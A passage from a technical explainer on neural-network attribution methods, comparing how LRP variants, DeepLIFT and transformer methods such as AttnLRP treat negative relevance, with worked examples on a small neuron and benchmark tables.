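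x₂ now has a minus sign, but −5 is two and a half times its contribution of −2, so having a sign does not make a score accurate. The negative inputs always share β times the neuron's relevance, however weak they are. If the weight of x₂ were −0.01, the output would be 6.99 and x₂ would score −6.99. If the weight were exactly zero, x₂ would score 0, and the other two scores would add up to 14, twice the output.

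*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) limits this effect by adding a small constant, 0.5 by default, to both denominators. The weak x₂ then scores −0.14, and the original x₂ scores −4. The paper also derives LRP-αβ, which deep Taylor decomposition had not justified, from a game in which two players trace paths back from the output. A negative weight passes the turn to the opponent, and an input's score is the difference between the two players' totals. The paper acknowledges that a network does not determine which game to use, so the user still has to choose the rule.

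Nam and Lee (2022), in *Gradient Hedging for Intensively Exploring Salient Interpretation beyond Neuron Activation*, show a similar problem in a picture of a dog and a cat. They explained the class "dog" once using only positive weights and once using only negative weights. The two maps looked much alike, because both depend on how active the neurons are. The dog gets large scores in both maps, so when LRP-αβ subtracts one from the other, the result depends on small differences between them.

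LRP-γ keeps all the weighted inputs in one sum and gives the positive ones extra weight. For a neuron with a positive sum, the formula is

R_i = R · (z_i + γ z_i⁺) / Σ (z_k + γ z_k⁺).

| Rule | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-γ, γ = 0 (fully signed) | 6 | −2 | 1 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 0.25 | 5.56 | −1.48 | 0.93 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | 5 | −0.83 | 0.83 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 10 | 4.40 | −0.13 | 0.73 |
| z⁺-rule (the limit as γ grows) | 4.29 | 0 | 0.71 |
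| LRP-αβ, α = 2, β = 1 | 8.57 | −5 | 1.43 |

On this neuron, LRP-γ understates the negative contribution and LRP-αβ overstates it. Under LRP-γ, a weak negative input keeps a weak score, so the jump described above does not occur.

LRP-αβ maps can depend very little on the last layers, even though they include negative scores. When Sixt and colleagues started the backward pass from different random vectors, the results still became nearly identical with α = 2 and β = 1. With α = 5 and β = 4, they converged less strongly on VGG-16 but still considerably on ResNet-50. Large enough values of α and β prevent convergence but make the maps noisy. The noise may come from large scores that mostly cancel. In the small neuron, α = 5 and β = 4 give scores of 21.43, −20 and 3.57, which add up to 5.

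### Composite LRP

Composite LRP uses different rules in different parts of the network. In the version that Sixt and colleagues tested, the fully connected layers use a fully signed rule and the convolutional layers use LRP-αβ with α = 1 or 2. The score of x₂ would therefore be −2 in a fully connected layer. In a convolutional layer, it would be 0 with α = 1 and −5 with α = 2.

This repairs the layers that converge fastest. On VGG-16, which has several dense layers, replacing the trained weights with random ones did change the maps, but mostly in the brightness of whole regions. The dense layers determined how much relevance each region received, but not which details the convolutional layers highlighted within it.

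The repair works less well on ResNet-50. That network averages each feature map over all locations before its only dense layer, so the backward pass sends the same gradient to every location. The last convolutional layers then mix relevance across their small grid, and the whole map converges.

Later non-negative layers can undo the effect of signed ones. In the two-neuron example from the previous section, two signed layers widen the gap between the classes from 1 to 3.61, and five non-negative layers below them then shrink it to 0.009.

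### Contrastive LRP

Contrastive LRP makes one z⁺-map for the chosen class and another for all the other classes together. It divides each map by its own total, subtracts the second from the first, and sets negative results to zero:

C_i = max(0, R_i(class) / Σ R_k(class) − R_i(others) / Σ R_k(others))

Suppose the small neuron's output is the score for one class, and the only other class has weighted inputs of 1, 1 and 3. The two normalised maps are (0.86, 0, 0.14) and (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). Subtracting the second from the first gives (0.66, −0.2, −0.46). Setting the negative values to zero gives the finished map, (0.66, 0, 0).

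Before the final cut, x₂ has a negative score because it supports the other class, not because its weight for the first class is negative. If x₂ lowered both class scores, it would get 0 in both maps and 0 in the difference. x₃ raises the first class's score but gets the lowest result, because it has a larger share in the other map. The subtraction therefore compares the two classes' shares and does not recover the negative evidence that the z⁺-rule removed.

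Contrastive LRP also cannot restore information that both maps have lost. After five layers, the maps in the two-neuron example were (0.572, 0.428) and (0.570, 0.430). Contrastive LRP turns them into (0.002, 0), and after rescaling for display, one neuron appears fully bright and the other black. Sixt and colleagues conclude that the method does not solve the convergence problem.

Contrastive excitation backpropagation, a related method, subtracts earlier, in the final dense layer. It calculates z⁺-shares for that layer's weights, calculates them again with every weight's sign reversed, and subtracts the second set from the first. If the small neuron were in that layer, its inputs would get 0.86, −1 and 0.14. The layers below use the ordinary z⁺-rule. The subtraction lets the final layer distinguish between classes, but Sixt and colleagues point out that a network with more dense layers would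 lose that distinction again.

### Relative attributing propagation

In relative attributing propagation, an earlier method by Nam, Lee and others, negative scores are instead meant to mark irrelevant background, so that positive and negative scores don't overlap on the same object. Nam and Lee explain that a highly active neuron matters to the decision through both its positive and negative weights, and should therefore get most of the relevance.

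Measured by influence alone, the share of each input is

R_i = R · |z_i| / Σ |z_k|,

the division that Bach and colleagues rejected. On the small neuron, it gives 3.33, 1.11 and 0.56. To make such scores signed, a method has to mark the less influential inputs as negative. Subtracting 1 from each score, for example, gives 2.33, 0.11 and −0.44. The minus sign is now on x₃, which raises the output, and x₂ has a positive score. A reader who took blue areas in such a map for negative evidence would misread it.

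Nam and Lee note that methods based on LRP can produce similar heatmaps for different classes, and they list this as a limitation. Their 2022 method starts from a map just before the network's final pooling layer, calculated much like Grad-CAM but without the ReLU. The layers above that point therefore influence the result through ordinary signed gradients. Sixt and colleagues did not test this method, so they did not measure how much its later layers matter.

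### Why DeepLIFT still depends on the last layers

With zero as the reference, DeepLIFT's basic rule gives the small neuron's inputs scores of 6, −2 and 1. A second rule, RevealCancel, gives 5.14, −1 and 0.86. It averages the effect of x₂ with and without the positive inputs. This input lowers the output by 2 when they are present and changes nothing when they are absent, because the ReLU is already off, so its score is −1.

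The difference from the z⁺-rule becomes clearer one layer down. Suppose x₂ comes from another neuron, x₂ = max(0, r − s), with r = 3 and s = 2. By lowering x₂, s raises the output. Without s, x₂ would be 3 and y would fall from 5 to 1. The rules divide the relevance of x₂ as follows:

| Rule | Relevance of x₂ | r | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT's basic rule | −2 | −6 | 4 |
| LRP-αβ, α = 2, β = 1 | −5 | −10 | 5 |
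| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | −0.83 | −1.25 | 0.42 |
| z⁺-rule | 0 | 0 | 0 |

DeepLIFT gives s a score of 4, which matches the effect of removing s. The score is positive because negative relevance passes through a negative weight. DeepLIFT tracks positive and negative relevance separately, and negative weights turn each into the other.

Sixt and colleagues tested whether this exchange keeps DeepLIFT dependent on the last layers. They altered the method so that positive relevance could pass only through positive weights and negative relevance only through negative weights. This creates two separate chains of matrices. The first converges because all its matrices are non-negative. The second has only non-positive matrices, but it converges too because the product of any two of them is non-negative.

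The altered version was among the fastest to converge, along with the z⁺-rule, while the original did not converge. Because the two versions differ only in the exchange, this is strong evidence that DeepLIFT needs the exchange to avoid converging. An exchange is not always enough, though, since LRP-αβ also gives s a positive score and still converges at α = 2 and β = 1.

### Transformer methods that keep only positive parts

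Transformers are the networks used in current language models and many image classifiers. They divide their input into tokens, such as parts of words or patches of an image. In each attention layer, several attention heads calculate how much information each token takes from every other token.

Transformers often use activation functions that can return negative values, so the z⁺-rule's assumption of non-negative inputs fails. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, adapt the rule by keeping only those products of activation and weight that are not negative. They also multiply the relevance of each attention weight by the gradient of the class score, keep the positive results, and average over the heads. Their follow-up, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder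 Transformers*, drops the relevance calculation and uses the attention weight itself:

Ā = average over heads of (gradient × attention weight)⁺

Both methods combine the averages from all the layers into one map, which has no negative scores.

The method sets negative contributions to zero before averaging across heads. If two heads contribute 3 and −4 to the same pair of tokens, this gives 1.5, whereas the signed average is −0.5. The 2020 paper criticises attention rollout, which simply combines attention weights across layers, because contributions that should cancel can add up to a high score. Removing negative contributions before averaging also prevents cancellation between heads.

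The 2020 method still responds to the class being explained, because the signed gradient enters at every attention layer before negative values are set to zero. Chefer and colleagues removed pixels from ImageNet photographs, starting with the highest scores, and measured the area under the accuracy curve, where lower is better. When they explained the correct class instead of the predicted one, their method improved from 17.03 to 16.04, while standard LRP with only positive parts went from 41.94 to 41.93.

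The 2020 and 2021 papers give little reason for removing negative values. The 2020 paper explains that the positive products resemble positive relevance, and the 2021 paper follows its example. The 2020 paper's ablation study tests three modified versions of the method, but all three remove negative values, so the study does not show whether removing them helped.

### Signed rules for language models

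The LRP variants that researchers now use for language models are mostly signed. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, object that the 2021 method of Chefer and colleagues ignores counteracting evidence. For the linear layers of language models, they use the ε-rule:

R_i = R · z_i / (Σ z_k + ε)

The small constant ε takes the sign of the sum and prevents division by a number close to zero. With ε = 0.5, the small neuron's scores are 5.45, −1.82 and 0.91. Every score shrinks by the same proportion and keeps its sign.

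An attention layer multiplies attention weights by value vectors, which hold the information that tokens pass on. AttnLRP assigns half of the relevance to each factor and propagates both halves backward. An earlier signed method, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants and assigns all the relevance to the values.

Achtibat and colleagues present their rules as an application of deep Taylor decomposition, and *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026), which uses AttnLRP, describes LRP the same way. In this literature, the name "deep Taylor decomposition" no longer implies non-negative scores. For several operations, AttnLRP takes the input itself as the reference. This gives gradient × input plus a remainder, and the scores can be positive or negative.

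To compare methods, Achtibat and colleagues removed tokens or image patches in two orders, most relevant first and least relevant first, and measured the area between the two curves. Higher is better:

| Method | ViT-B/16, photographs | Llama 2, film reviews | Llama 2, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |
| CP-LRP with the ε-rule | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| CP-LRP with LRP-γ | 6.06 | not tested | not tested |
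| 2021 method by Chefer and colleagues | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| Gradient × input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 |

AttnLRP was best on all three tasks, but the results do not show that signed methods are better in general. On Wikipedia text, the method without negative scores beat CP-LRP, and gradient × input did poorly on every task. The methods also differ in much more than how they treat the sign.

Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, tested whether the sign of a token's relevance is informative. They explained why a model preferred a singular verb to a plural one, or the reverse, by propagating the difference between the model's scores for the two words. One of their measures counts a token as correct if it is part of the verb's subject and has positive relevance, or if it is outside the subject and has zero or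 negative relevance.

On Llama-3.2-1B, AttnLRP placed part of the subject among its two highest-scoring tokens in 88% of sentences, compared with 24% for random scores. But by the sign measure it was correct on only 38% of tokens, compared with 50% for random scores. Most tokens outside the subject must therefore have had positive scores, so a user could not have found the subject by looking for them. Arras and colleagues conclude that the measure wrongly assumes every word outside the subject counts against the verb form.

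*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that a score can depend on how a programmer writes a formula. For the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, AttnLRP's equal split gives the factors scores of 6, 6 and 12 if the network multiplies the first two numbers first, but 12, 6 and 6 if it multiplies the last two first. Setting any one factor to zero lowers the product by 24. The paper also found that on the language model BERT, CP-LRP agreed better than AttnLRP with the effect of removing single tokens, although AttnLRP does better when many tokens are removed in order.

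Signed relevance is also useful inside a model. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) uses LRP to predict how the score changes, up or down, when a researcher replaces one component's output with its output on a different prompt. For one type of layer in GPT-2 Large, gradient-based predictions had a correlation of 0.006 with the measured effects, compared with 0.956 for LRP-based predictions. Both kinds of prediction are signed, so the improvement came from the propagation rules.

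*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) uses AttnLRP, chosen for its faithfulness, to study language model errors. It explains the difference between two possible next tokens, as Arras and colleagues did. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) calculates signed relevance with a version of the ε-rule, then averages the absolute values over many examples. This discards the sign, as a saliency map does.

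### Vision transformers favour positive contributions

For image classifiers, Achtibat and colleagues recommend LRP-γ because the ε-rule gave noisy maps. They saw no such noise in language models and suggest that this may be because text is discrete. Switching CP-LRP from the ε-rule to LRP-γ raised its result on photographs from 2.53 to 6.06.

This is the most direct evidence from transformers that weakening negative relevance can help, since the rest of the method stayed the same. However, LRP-γ also increases the denominator, from 5 to 12 for the small neuron at γ = 1. Larger denominators make extreme scores less likely, so some of the improvement may come from greater stability. Achtibat and colleagues add that users have to tune γ for each model and dataset.

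*Playing the Network Backward* compared signed and positive-only methods on 565 ImageNet photographs, using settings chosen for how well they located objects:

| Method on ViT-B/16 | Localisation (higher is better) | Pixel removal (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.644 | 6.43 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 2 | 0.644 | 6.64 |
| LRP-αβ, α = 2, β = 1 | 0.509 | 6.97 |
| LRP-αβ, adapted to favour the strongest paths | 0.711 | 7.48 |
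| 2020 method by Chefer and colleagues | 0.615 | 7.60 |
| 2021 method by Chefer and colleagues | 0.533 | 7.62 |

The 2020 method located objects almost as well as AttnLRP, but removing the pixels it rated highest lowered the class score less. This may be partly because its maps are coarser, with one score per image patch. The adapted version of LRP-αβ located objects best, but did worse than the ordinary version at finding the pixels that affect the class score.

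AttnLRP's settings in this comparison included γ = 0.25 for convolutional layers and γ = 0.05 for linear ones. On the small neuron, these would give x₂ scores of −1.48 and −1.87 respectively, so AttnLRP, the best method on the pixel-removal test, still kept most of the negative contribution.

Ordinary LRP-αβ changed least under small disturbances of the image, but its maps also changed least when random weights replaced the trained ones. Even with every layer randomized, its pixel ranking had a correlation of 0.454 with the original, the highest of the methods tested. Some similarity is reasonable, as Binder and colleagues showed, but a user looking for faults in the trained weights has reason to prefer a method that responds more to changes in them.
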